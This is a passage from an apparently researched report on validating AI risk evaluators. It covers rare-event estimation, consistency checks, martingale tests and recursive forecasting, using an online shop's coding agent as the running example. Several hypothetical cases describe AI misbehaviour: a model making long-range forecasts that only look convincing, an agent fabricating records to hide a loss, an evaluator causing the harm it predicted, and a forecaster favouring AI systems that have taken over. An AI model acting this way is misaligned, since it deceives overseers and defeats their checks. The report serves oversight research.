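Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion by training the modified copy to produce the event. In their most easily checked tests, on events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even including the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Yang and colleagues warn that you cannot tell from the weights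 in a sample whether the copy has missed a way the event can happen. They could detect such misses because they knew the true probabilities.

The Center has also made progress on its original idea. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of rare outputs without running any inputs through the network. With about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, their typical error was under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000. So far the method works well only for simple, untrained networks with random weights.

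### Extrapolating from the most dangerous cases

A company may also want to forecast the worst case among a million future requests from a test on a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by extending the pattern among the most dangerous requests in the test:

1. For each request, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the harmful behavior, even if no sampled answer has shown it.
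2. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the expected highest score among n requests, and convert it back into a probability.

The line has a basis in extreme value theory, a branch of statistics showing that the far ends of many distributions have similar shapes.

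For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have a p of at least 1 in a million and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, −ln p falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, to 6.1 for 10,000 and 4.1 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests should therefore have a p of about 1.7%, compared with about 0.01% for the most dangerous request in the test.

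Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with about 250 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average error. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

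Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was only a factor of 1.5. This test was also easier, because the probabilities were high enough to measure with 100 to 500 answers per request.

Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed sentence with their importance sampling estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts matched well. This was a much easier test than forecasting from 1,000 requests to 90,000, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and the random split could put rewordings of the same question in both.

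Jones and colleagues never forecast more than about a thousandfold increase, and they assumed that future requests would resemble those in the test. The line also depends on only ten requests, so one unusual request can shift the forecast a lot. The shop could apply the method to its evaluator's ten highest predictions this month to forecast the highest number the evaluator will return next year, but this wouldn't show whether that number is right.

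### Near misses and precursors

The shop can collect evidence faster by also recording precursors, events that usually come before the harm. If records can be lost only after the agent deletes a table without checking the backup, then

P(loss) = P(unchecked deletion) × P(loss, given an unchecked deletion)

Suppose 1 script in 200 makes an unchecked deletion, and 1 in 50 of those deletions leads to a loss. In 10,000 scripts, the shop would expect only one loss but about 50 unchecked deletions, which is enough to test how well the evaluator predicts them. The evaluator can give each script a probability of an unchecked deletion, and the shop can score those predictions within weeks.

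This tests the prediction of a loss only if the shop knows how often an unchecked deletion leads to one. If the true figure is 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 50, the risk of a loss is 1 in 1,000. An evaluator could then be perfectly calibrated for deletions and still understate the risk of a loss tenfold.

Counting near misses does not solve this by itself. Suppose 10,000 scripts produce 50 unchecked deletions and no loss. By the rule of three, at most about 3 in 50 such deletions lead to a loss, so the upper limit on the overall risk is

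50/10,000 × 3/50 = 3/10,000

This is exactly the limit that the shop would have calculated from 10,000 harmless scripts without recording any deletions.

To gain anything, the shop needs separate evidence about the second step. It could restore the database to its state just before each of the 50 deletions and let the agent continue 20 times from each in a sandbox. If none of these 1,000 runs caused a loss, the limit for the second step would fall to about 0.3%, and the limit on the overall risk to about 1.5 in 100,000. The overall limit is somewhat optimistic, because runs from the same starting point are not fully independent and the rate of deletions is itself uncertain. The sandbox must also match the real system, including any faults in its backups.

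The precursor must also come before every loss the evaluator is meant to predict. A script that overwrites addresses instead of deleting them would never be counted as a near miss. And if the developer trains the agent to avoid unchecked deletions, the agent may switch to overwriting, so near misses could become rarer while the risk stays the same.

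## Consistency tests that need no outcome

A checker can sometimes show that a probability is wrong before anything has happened, because probabilities can contradict each other. Suppose the online shop's evaluator gives a 2% probability that a script will lose customer records within 30 days. In a separate session, the shop asks for the probability that the script will lose no records in that time, and the evaluator gives 90%. Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 92%, so at least one is wrong. The check does not show which, but it takes seconds and needs no harm label.

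### The checks

The same idea works for any group of questions whose answers logically constrain each other.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(loss) + P(no loss) = 1 | 2% for a loss, 90% for no loss |
| Paraphrase | The same event gets the same probability | 2% that the script "will lose customer records", 6% that it "will cause one or more customer records to go missing" |
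| Longer horizon | P(loss within 30 days) ≤ P(loss within a year) | 2% within 30 days, 1% within a year |
| Conditional probability | P(unchecked deletion) × P(loss, given an unchecked deletion) = P(both) | 10%, 20% and 5%, when the last should be 2% |

Another check uses a fact the evaluator is unsure of. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that the backup is complete, a 2% chance of a loss if the backup is complete, and a 30% chance of a loss if it is not. To be consistent, its overall probability of a loss must be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

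The questions must have exactly the same meaning. If one assumes that the script runs and another allows for the guardrail blocking it, the answers can differ for a good reason. Losing records and corrupting them are also different events, so a paraphrase that swaps the two can make a consistent evaluator look inconsistent.

### The profit a bettor could guarantee

To compare a violation of the negation rule with a violation of the conditional rule, a checker needs a common unit, such as money. The checker can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and let a bettor buy or sell at those prices. If an evaluator gives an event a probability of 2% and its negation 90%, the bettor can buy both tickets for $0.92. One of them is certain to pay $1, so the bettor makes $0.08 whether or not the event happens.

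The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a bettor can guarantee a profit against a set of stated probabilities if and only if no single probability distribution fits them all. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this theorem to test AI models. If no combination of bets guarantees a profit against a model's answers, no other consistency test can find a fault in that set of answers.

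A second version of the measure uses the logarithmic score. The bettor replaces the evaluator's probabilities with a consistent set and earns the improvement in the total score. For a negation pair p and q, the largest improvement that the bettor can guarantee is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 2% and 90%, this is 0.033. The bettor can answer 4.5% and 95.5% and beat the evaluator's total score by that amount whether or not the script loses any records. This proves that the original pair is faulty, but not that 4.5% is correct.

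*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduced this version and counted a result of 0.01 or more as a failure. Answers of 50% and 60% to a negation pair just reach that level. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, so paraphrases rated at 2% and 6% fail, while paraphrases rated at 50% and 54% pass. However, it is too lenient for very rare harms. If the evaluator returned 1 in 10,000 for one wording and 1 in 1,000 for another, the result would be only about 0.0005, although the answers differ tenfold. For such harms, the shop should also check the ratio between the answers.

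### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Using these checks on AI forecasts goes back to Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They wanted to find mistakes in systems whose answers people cannot grade. One was Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board should not affect who wins. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

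Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants. The probabilities a model gives for a question and its negation should add up to 100%. The totals were off by more than 20 points, a strong violation, in 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. On questions testing Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, the rates of strong violations were 68.6% and 58.8%. This second test was stricter because it used the square root of the discrepancy, so a gap of 4 points was enough to count. In another test, which paraphrased the questions, random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

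None of this showed that consistent forecasters are more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested whether they are, using eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-mini. They ran most of the models both with and without written reasoning. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the events came after the models' training data ended and had known outcomes by September 2024. The researchers used these questions to build groups of related questions for ten consistency checks, and they asked the models each question separately.

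They then correlated each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| One event implies another, as with longer horizons | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

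The conditional probability check was the best guide on the platform questions and close to the best on the news questions, possibly because it is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks, but it fails the conditional check because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

The correlations come from at most 14 combinations of model and prompt, so the smaller ones are weak evidence. They may also arise because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks combined. A correlation across forecasters can help the shop choose between two evaluators, but it can't confirm that 2% is right for a particular script.

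### Newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. For each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date, Andrews and Sarkar asked the models 14 separate questions about what range the next day's return would be in. In one case, a model gave 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for either, although the first two add up to 78.33%.

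The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar of tickets for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models had training data from after the test dates, so memory may have improved their Brier scores, but it would not invalidate the consistency measure.

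Inconsistency depended heavily on how the questions were asked. GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared when it received all 14 questions at once. The shop should therefore put its questions to the evaluator in separate sessions, as a guardrail would, or it will measure only whether the evaluator can make a list of numbers add up. Irrelevant remarks in the request, such as a gut feeling of "around 70%" from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting, increased inconsistency, in some cases about tenfold. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also produced more inconsistency. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on simpler checks, such as rating Bitcoin no more likely to pass $220,000 than $200,000.

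Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar at all three horizons, and they could calculate it years before anyone can compute a Brier score for those forecasts.

### Predictions that change over time

An evaluator that updates its predictions can be tested in another way. Suppose it first gives a 10% probability that a script run on June 1 will lose records by July 1, then revises the figure as logs come in. The end date has to stay fixed, because "within the next 30 days" describes a different event every day.

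If the evaluator is rational, nobody can predict from its current probability whether its next one will be higher or lower on average. Suppose it reports a 10% probability of harm today. If its information already implied an average of 15% tomorrow, it should have reported 15% today. Mathematicians call a sequence of probabilities with this property a martingale.

The property also determines how much the predictions should move. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by the squared change in probability and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0 and 100%. If the probability changes from p to p + d, then

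(p + d)(1 − p − d) = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)d − d²

Rearranging gives

d² = fall in uncertainty + (1 − 2p)d

Without predictable drift, d averages zero whatever p is, so the last term averages zero too. The expected squared movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This holds at every step, so it also holds for the total. Once the outcome is known, the uncertainty is zero, so the expected total movement from 10% is

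0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

For example, suppose the first error log raises the probability to 30% in a fifth of cases and lowers it to 5% in the rest. The average is still 10%, and the expected squared movement is 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.01. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.08, so it has also fallen by 0.01, from 0.09. The shop can make this comparison on day 1, before it knows any outcomes. An average movement well above the fall in uncertainty suggests that the evaluator overreacts to new information or that its answers are noisy. Too little movement suggests that it underreacts.

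### Why the movement test needs many cases

A single series of predictions proves little. Most scripts rated at 10% turn out harmless, and their probability may fall to zero in steps of one point, for a total movement of 0.001. This is far below the expected 0.09, but a rational evaluator could produce it nine times in ten and make up the difference when a loss occurs and the probability jumps. No single series can therefore prove that an evaluator moves too little, as Augenblick and Rabin show. A single series can show that an evaluator moves too much, but their 95% limit for a series that starts at 10% is 1.64, and the evaluator would have to move between 10% and 30% about 41 times to reach it.

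Even with many series, the range is wide if the checker assumes nothing about how information arrives. For 200 series starting at 50%, the expected total movement is 50, and the guaranteed 95% range is 14.6 to 85.4. An ordinary test of averages gives a much narrower range, but Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when the total movement is at least 3. The shop could expect to reach that with about 33 predictions starting at 10%, or about 150 starting at 2%. Rare harms remain a problem, because at a probability of 1 in 10,000 the shop would need about 30,000 predictions, as many cases as the rule of three requires.

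Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found a different fault in language models, using a related test that checks whether the belief a model states before reasoning predicts how reasoning changes it. In 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, a higher starting belief went with a larger upward change, so reasoning tended to strengthen the models' first opinions. On forecasting questions, a stronger tendency went with worse Brier scores. But these changes came from the models' own reasoning, whereas the shop's evaluator would be updating on new logs.

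### Consistent and wrong

An evaluator can pass all these tests and still be badly wrong. Suppose it gives a 10% chance of an unchecked deletion, a 2% chance that such a deletion leads to a loss, and a 0.2% chance of both. If the true chance of a loss after an unchecked deletion is 20%, the 0.2% is ten times too low, but the three answers are consistent and no bettor can guarantee a profit from them. The movement test can miss the error too. If the evaluator kept returning 0.2% whatever the logs contained, both its movement and its fall in uncertainty would be zero until the outcome was known.

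Consistency may also stop indicating accuracy once developers train for it. Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency somewhat. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model on forecasting questions reduced the guaranteed profit by 15% across the ten checks, although negation got worse. Conversely, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found that training models to drift less improved their calibration on multiple-choice questions, but it warns that an absence of drift does not guarantee calibration.

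Paleka and colleagues tried correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts. For each question, they also obtained a forecast for its negation, then replaced the two with the consistent pair that a bettor would choose. After four rounds, negation failures fell from 43% to 9%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. This can happen because the guaranteed improvement applies to the total score on both questions. If the forecast for the negation is the less accurate of the two, combining them can make the original forecast worse.

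Applying the same method to paraphrases improved the Brier score to 0.175. Correcting for both negation and paraphrase hardly changed the average violation across all ten checks, from 0.030 to 0.031, but worsened the Brier score to 0.202.

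## Scoring earlier predictions against later ones

Consistency tests cannot catch an evaluator that is consistently wrong, because they don't compare its answers with events. Recursive validation over time adds that comparison at the end of a chain of forecasts. The online shop checks each month's forecast against the next month's, and checks the last one against what happened. Most of the scores arrive long before the outcome, but they are little evidence of accuracy unless the outcome is eventually observed.

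### Why distant forecasts may be poor

Redwood Research proposed recursive forecasting in April 2026 to address a problem that ordinary training can cause. Developers usually reward a model soon after it answers. If a forecast resolves within about a month, they can base the reward on its accuracy. For longer forecasts, they have to reward answers that look good at the time, often as judged by another model. A model that optimizes only for near-term success then has a reason to make its short-term forecasts accurate, but its long-term forecasts only need to be convincing.

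The proposal illustrates this with an imaginary model called Requiem, whose forecasts are excellent up to a month ahead. In August 2032, its users ask about the November election. Requiem's reasoning is more polished than in its short-range forecasts, but the forecast soon proves wrong, even on intermediate questions of a kind the model normally gets right. Requiem could have made a better forecast, but nobody had rewarded it for accuracy at that range. If the shop's evaluator had this fault, a good record at 30 days would not reveal it.

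### A chain with four dates

Suppose a script runs on June 1, and the shop wants to know the probability that it will have lost customer records by September 1.

1. On June 1, the shop asks the evaluator what it will predict on July 1 about its own August 1 forecast of a loss. The evaluator answers 4%.
2. On July 1, the shop asks what the evaluator will forecast on August 1. The logs now show some failed address lookups, and the answer is 7%. The shop scores the June answer against this one, which gives a squared error of (0.04 − 0.07)² = 0.0009.
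3. On August 1, the shop asks for the probability of a loss by September 1. A comparison with the backup has explained most of the failed lookups, so the evaluator answers 2%. The July answer gets a squared error of 0.0025.
4. On September 1, an engineer finds no loss and enters 0. The August answer gets a squared error of 0.0004.

Each answer earns its reward within a month, soon enough to influence a model like Requiem. The questions on the first two dates sound odd, but to get the best score, an evaluator should answer them with its ordinary probability of a loss.

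To see why, one can work backward. The August answer faces the real outcome, so the best answer is the evaluator's true belief. The July answer faces the August one. If the evaluator expects the August answer to be 1% with probability 0.9 and 11% with probability 0.1, its expected squared error for an answer p is

(p − 0.02)² + 0.0009

The best answer is therefore 2%, the average of the possible August answers. By the no-drift property, this is also the probability of a loss as of July. The same reasoning applies to June. Redwood Research argues that the evaluator would gain nothing by predicting its own future mistakes, because in July it will have a reason to avoid any mistake it can foresee in June.

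Human forecasters could use such a chain too. A reader of *Higher Order Forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested one for events in 2050, because few people will work hard for a reward that is decades away. Someone replied that ordinary prediction markets should already work this way, because a trader who expects the price to rise next week can buy now and sell then.

### The temporal-difference update

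The chain closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a way of training a model on the differences between its successive predictions. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method immediately raises its predictions for days like Monday. A conventional method waits until Saturday and then raises or lowers them, depending on whether it rains.

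The update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

| Symbol | Meaning | In the shop's chain |
|---|---|---|
| s | Current state | The script, database and logs on June 1 |
| s′ | Next state | The same things on July 1 |
| V(s) | Current prediction | 4% |
| V(s′) | Next prediction | 7% |
| r | Anything that counts toward the outcome and happens between the two dates | 0 for no loss, 1 for a loss, which ends the chain |
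| γ | Weight on the future | 1, because a later loss counts as much as an early one |
| α | Size of the correction | 0.1, for example |

The bracket contains the prediction error, which here is 0 + 7% − 4% = 3 points. With α = 0.1, the training raises the prediction for states like June 1 from 4% to 4.3%. The last link has no next prediction, so the training uses the outcome instead, and the August prediction falls from 2% to 1.8%.

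A later prediction can be a better basis for judging an earlier one than the final outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game in which a player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to one that the player knows loses 90% of the time. The player happens to win. Judging by the result alone, the player would conclude that the unfamiliar position was good, but the better conclusion is that it was bad and the win was lucky, because the position led to one that usually loses.

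The shop example shows the same advantage. If the true risk is 2%, the outcomes have a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, while the August answers in the example above have a variance of 0.0009. To measure the average to within a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, the shop would need 4,900 outcomes but only 225 August answers. However, the shop would be measuring the average August answer, which may differ from the true risk.

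Recursive forecasting is mainly a way to get the best predictions from a model that already predicts well, whereas temporal-difference learning mainly makes a model better at predicting. Redwood Research therefore hopes that recursive forecasting might work even before any training. The proposal reports no experiments, and the evidence so far comes from related methods.

### How errors add up

Sutton's analysis rests on a simple identity. If P₁ to P_m are successive predictions and y is the outcome, then

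y − P₁ = (P₂ − P₁) + (P₃ − P₂) + … + (y − P_m)

The error of the first prediction is the sum of all the later changes. Random changes tend to cancel out, but changes in the same direction add up.

Suppose the shop extends the horizon to October 1, so that the chain has four links. The true risk is 2%, and each forecast is on average 2 points higher than the next. The September forecasts then average 4%, the August ones 6%, the July ones 8% and the June ones 10%. The June forecasts are on average 8 points too high, although each check shows a gap of only 2 points. The four gaps together add 4 × 0.0004 = 0.0016 to the squared-error scores, whereas the June error measured directly adds 0.0064.

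The shop should therefore keep its June forecasts and also score them against the outcomes when those arrive. If the true rate is 2%, the shop needs outcomes for about 400 scripts to show, at two standard deviations, that a forecast of 4% is too high. It needs about 60 to show that a forecast of 10% is too high.

Some errors enter the chain only once but affect every forecast in it. Suppose the evaluator overrates the danger of failed lookups, which adds 2 points to its September forecast. Its earlier forecasts correctly anticipate the September forecast, so they are also 2 points too high, and comparing the forecasts with each other shows no gap. Only a comparison with outcomes can reveal this error, however many dates the chain has.

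If the evaluator has, for example, a slight preference for giving high answers and expects to have it in later forecasts too, an error enters at every link. In a simple model from Redwood Research, the accumulated error grows linearly with the number of links under the Brier score and exponentially under the logarithmic score. For rare harms, each link adds or subtracts a fixed number of percentage points under the Brier score, and multiplies the forecast by a roughly fixed factor under the logarithmic score. If a preference for reassuring answers cuts each forecast to two-thirds of the next, a true risk of 2% becomes 0.4% after four links, although no forecast differs from the next by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

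Training can correct errors of this kind because the gap between each forecast and the average of the next one is measurable. In the following example, each round of training moves every forecast halfway toward that average.

| Rounds of training | June | July | August | September | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2% |
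| 10 | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |

The correction starts at the outcomes and moves back through the earlier forecasts. After two rounds, the September forecasts are nearly right, but the June forecasts are still 2 points above the July ones. If the shop never checked the September forecasts against outcomes, they would stay at 4%, and training would bring all the earlier ones to 4% as well. Each earlier forecast would then match the next one, but the evaluator would still predict twice the true risk.

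### Long chains in practice

An experiment with a simulated combination lock suggests that this accumulation is a real problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues built a row of up to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two moves is correct, and the other sends the player back to the start. They trained one program to match each estimate to its estimate one step later, and another to match each estimate to its estimate 64 steps later, which reduces the number of links by a factor of 64.

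Both programs had similar gaps between successive estimates, but the one-step program's estimates were much further from the truth. Anyone who judged the programs only by those gaps would have missed this difference. The one-step program's errors grew with distance from the end of the row, and larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all. Unlike a harm evaluator, the programs were also learning which moves to make, so the size of the effect may not be the same for an evaluator.

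The shop should therefore use the fewest links that still give timely feedback. If a model responds to rewards up to a month away, daily checks over a year would add about 350 links without improving its incentives.

Another way to shorten a chain is to join long segments. *Transitive RL* (2025) estimates the distance to a goal by combining two shorter estimates, one to an intermediate point and one from there to the goal, and tests this on tasks of up to 3,000 steps. Repeated halving reduces 3,000 steps to one in about 12 rounds. However, *GTRL* (2026) finds that the rule converges to the value of the luckiest route in the data. An evaluator with that flaw would estimate how well a script could turn out instead of how well it usually does. To fix this, *GTRL* restores the temporal-difference update for single steps, where that update is reliable.

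### Evidence from hospitals and markets

The closest test on a real harm is *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (Frost, Li and Harris, 2024), which used the records of about 65,000 American intensive care patients to train models that predict death. One model learned from its own prediction about a day later, with actual deaths and discharges as the final targets. The others learned directly from whether patients had died within a set period, from 1 to 28 days.

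A model's score was how often it gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Deaths within | Chained model | Best model trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day, same hospital | 0.874 | 0.901 |
| 28 days, same hospital | 0.839 | 0.801 |
| 1 day, Salzburg | 0.865 | 0.871 |
| 28 days, Salzburg | 0.788 | 0.692 |

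Training on outcomes worked better for one-day predictions, and training on later predictions worked better for 28-day predictions, especially in an Austrian hospital that had supplied no training data. Frost and colleagues' explanation is that chance has a large effect on what happens to a patient over a month, and a model trained on final outcomes tends to memorize the results of that chance. For example, two patients may be in almost the same condition tomorrow, but one later dies and the other recovers. The model trained on later predictions gives both a risk of about 50% today, while a model trained on outcomes may learn 100% for the one who dies and 0% for the other.

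These results support using the chain to train an evaluator, but they are weaker evidence for using it to validate one, because the measure depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. The chained model would have had the same result if it had doubled every risk.

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) explains when chaining helps. In its example, a company compares 100 web page designs by how many visitors end up buying. Suppose each design gets 1,000 visitors, 5% of them go to the checkout page, and 2% of those buy. Each design then gets about one sale, far too few to rank the designs. But the company can estimate the 2% from all 5,000 checkout visits together and multiply it by the share of each design's visitors who go to checkout.

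Chaining helps because different paths pass through the same intermediate state. In one simulation with 120 steps, it reduced the mean squared error of an estimate about fivefold, and that of the estimated difference between two starting points up to a hundredfold. A guardrail has to estimate this kind of difference when it compares running a script with not running it.

The method is biased if the intermediate state leaves out something that affects the outcome. For example, a misleading page might send many people to the checkout who never intended to buy. Similarly, a deletion is more dangerous for the shop if a script has already switched off the backups. If the July evaluation doesn't account for what happened before the deletion, it will push the June forecast toward the wrong probability.

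Chaining can also use cases that are still open. In *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis*, Maystre and Russo use the fact that the chance of surviving k more steps must equal the average chance of surviving k − 1 steps from the next state. A patient with only two visits so far still provides a link between those visits. They tested the method on 312 patients with a rare liver disease and 467 with HIV, more than half of whom were still alive when observation ended. On the liver data, it ranked patients by survival better than direct training did. On the HIV data, where only one measurement changed over time, it ranked them about as well as a model that used only each patient's first visit. The shop's checks may come at irregular intervals, and Fah, Greiner and Dixon (2026) propose an extension for that case in *Temporally consistent survival prediction for non-uniform longitudinal data*.

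The closest evidence for language models comes from market prices. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained small models to match the current price on the prediction market Polymarket. Their average logarithmic score against those prices was between 0.31 and 0.42, compared with 0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Levy instead trained models on final outcomes, they ended up answering 50% to every question.

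This comparison favors the models trained on market prices. The test used the same kind of price as the training, so it does not show that those models predicted events better. The models trained on outcomes also got their information in a different way, and Levy adds in an October 2026 note that a flaw in the training method weakened their results. Finally, the comparison used the price at the time of the forecast, whereas recursive validation would use a later one.

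A controlled test by Levy isolates the effect of chance more cleanly, using school mathematics problems with answers from 25 to 75. One model was trained on the correct answers. Another was trained on random draws of 100 or 0, where the percentage chance of drawing 100 equaled the correct answer. After 512 examples, the first model got about 75% of answers right and the second about 65%, slightly worse than a model that had learned only the answer format. Training on an accurate probability therefore works far better than training on a single outcome, but the shop does not know whether its July forecast is accurate.

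Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the choice between outcomes and market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Outcomes are authoritative but rare and late, while market prices are plentiful but reflect traders' errors. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using outcomes as well as prices, because it is hard for a model trained only on prices to outperform the market.

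A later forecast is also not always better. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave models either the latest news item on a question or the whole sequence to date. The full sequence did not bring their revisions closer to those of human forecasters, and often made them worse, because the models overreacted to minor items. If the July evaluation treats every failed lookup as a sign of disaster, scoring the June evaluation against it will favor June estimates that are also too high.

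### What the chain depends on

The last forecast must be scored against a real outcome, and that outcome must be recorded correctly. Suppose the coding agent loses some addresses, then fills the gaps with plausible ones in both the table and the backup. The engineer enters 0 for no harm, and the evaluator learns from the chain that scripts of this kind are safe. Redwood Research compares such tampering to a thief stealing a diamond and putting a photograph of it in front of the security camera. The risk is greater if developers train another model to get favorable forecasts from the chain, because that model can then improve its forecasts by corrupting the measurements.

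The forecast must also not make itself come true. In an example from the proposal, several AI companies ask a shared forecaster whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. It predicts that they will not, so each company speeds up, and the forecast comes true. Every link in the chain may still score well. This is called performative prediction, and a chain creates more opportunities for it than a single forecast does, especially if the evaluator can act between the dates, for example by predicting a loss in June and then causing it in July.

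Finally, the model has to believe that the shop will score it as promised. If it thinks the question is only a test and no score will follow, it has no reason to be accurate and may go back to giving answers that look good. Developers can earn this trust by consistently keeping their promises. Redwood Research suggests that rewarding only some answers might work almost as well as rewarding all of them.

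Even then, the proposal helps only with models that optimize for a good score. A model that optimizes for pleasing the person asking would still give a pleasing answer in June, whatever score it predicted it would get in July.

### Harms that end the scoring

Some harms would destroy the means of scoring predictions about them. A small example is a script that might delete the customer table and every backup and log, leaving the engineer nothing to compare the prediction with. The extreme case is a takeover, in which AI systems escape their developers' control.

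Suppose the true chance of a takeover by the end of the chain is 10%, and nobody will score any forecasts after a takeover. The last forecast is then scored only in the 90% of cases without a takeover, so 0% gets the best score. The forecast before it is scored on how well it predicts the last one, so its best answer is also 0%, and the same holds for each earlier forecast. Every forecast in the chain then puts the risk at 0%, and every one that anyone can check gets a perfect score.

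Redwood Research worries about a worse case, in which AI systems take over and might then score the forecasts themselves. A forecaster that predicts this has an incentive to give whatever answer those systems would reward. More frequent checks do not help, because each forecast is still scored against the next one, and those systems might score the last.

The proposal's main advice is to use the chain for events that will resolve well before any takeover. For takeover itself, developers could forecast a measurable warning event, such as the first failures of the safeguards meant to contain AI systems. Redwood Research suggests that the measurement come before a takeover by at least the full period over which the forecaster cares about rewards. If that period is a month, measuring a week before the takeover would be too late, because the new controllers could still change the forecaster's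 reward.

Like the shop's unchecked deletions, a warning event covers only part of the risk. A takeover might happen without such a failure first, and no outcome has ever tested an estimate of how often a takeover would follow one.

Forecasting the warning event may still be more useful than forecasting takeover itself, because people can act on the forecast in time. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* similarly concludes from earlier forecasting tournaments that the most valuable contributors are likely to be people who keep revising short-range forecasts and so guide small, timely policy changes.

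## Scoring an evaluator against other evaluators

A chain of forecasts by one model can take months to reach an outcome, and a mistake the model always makes affects every forecast in the chain. The online shop can get a score within minutes by comparing its evaluator with a different one. If its evaluator gives a script a 2% chance of losing customer records and the second gives 9%, the score is the squared difference, 0.0049.

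What that number is worth depends on the second evaluator. Let p be the prediction, r the second evaluator's prediction, called the reference, and y the outcome. Then

(p − y)² = (p − r)² + (r − y)² + 2(p − r)(r − y)

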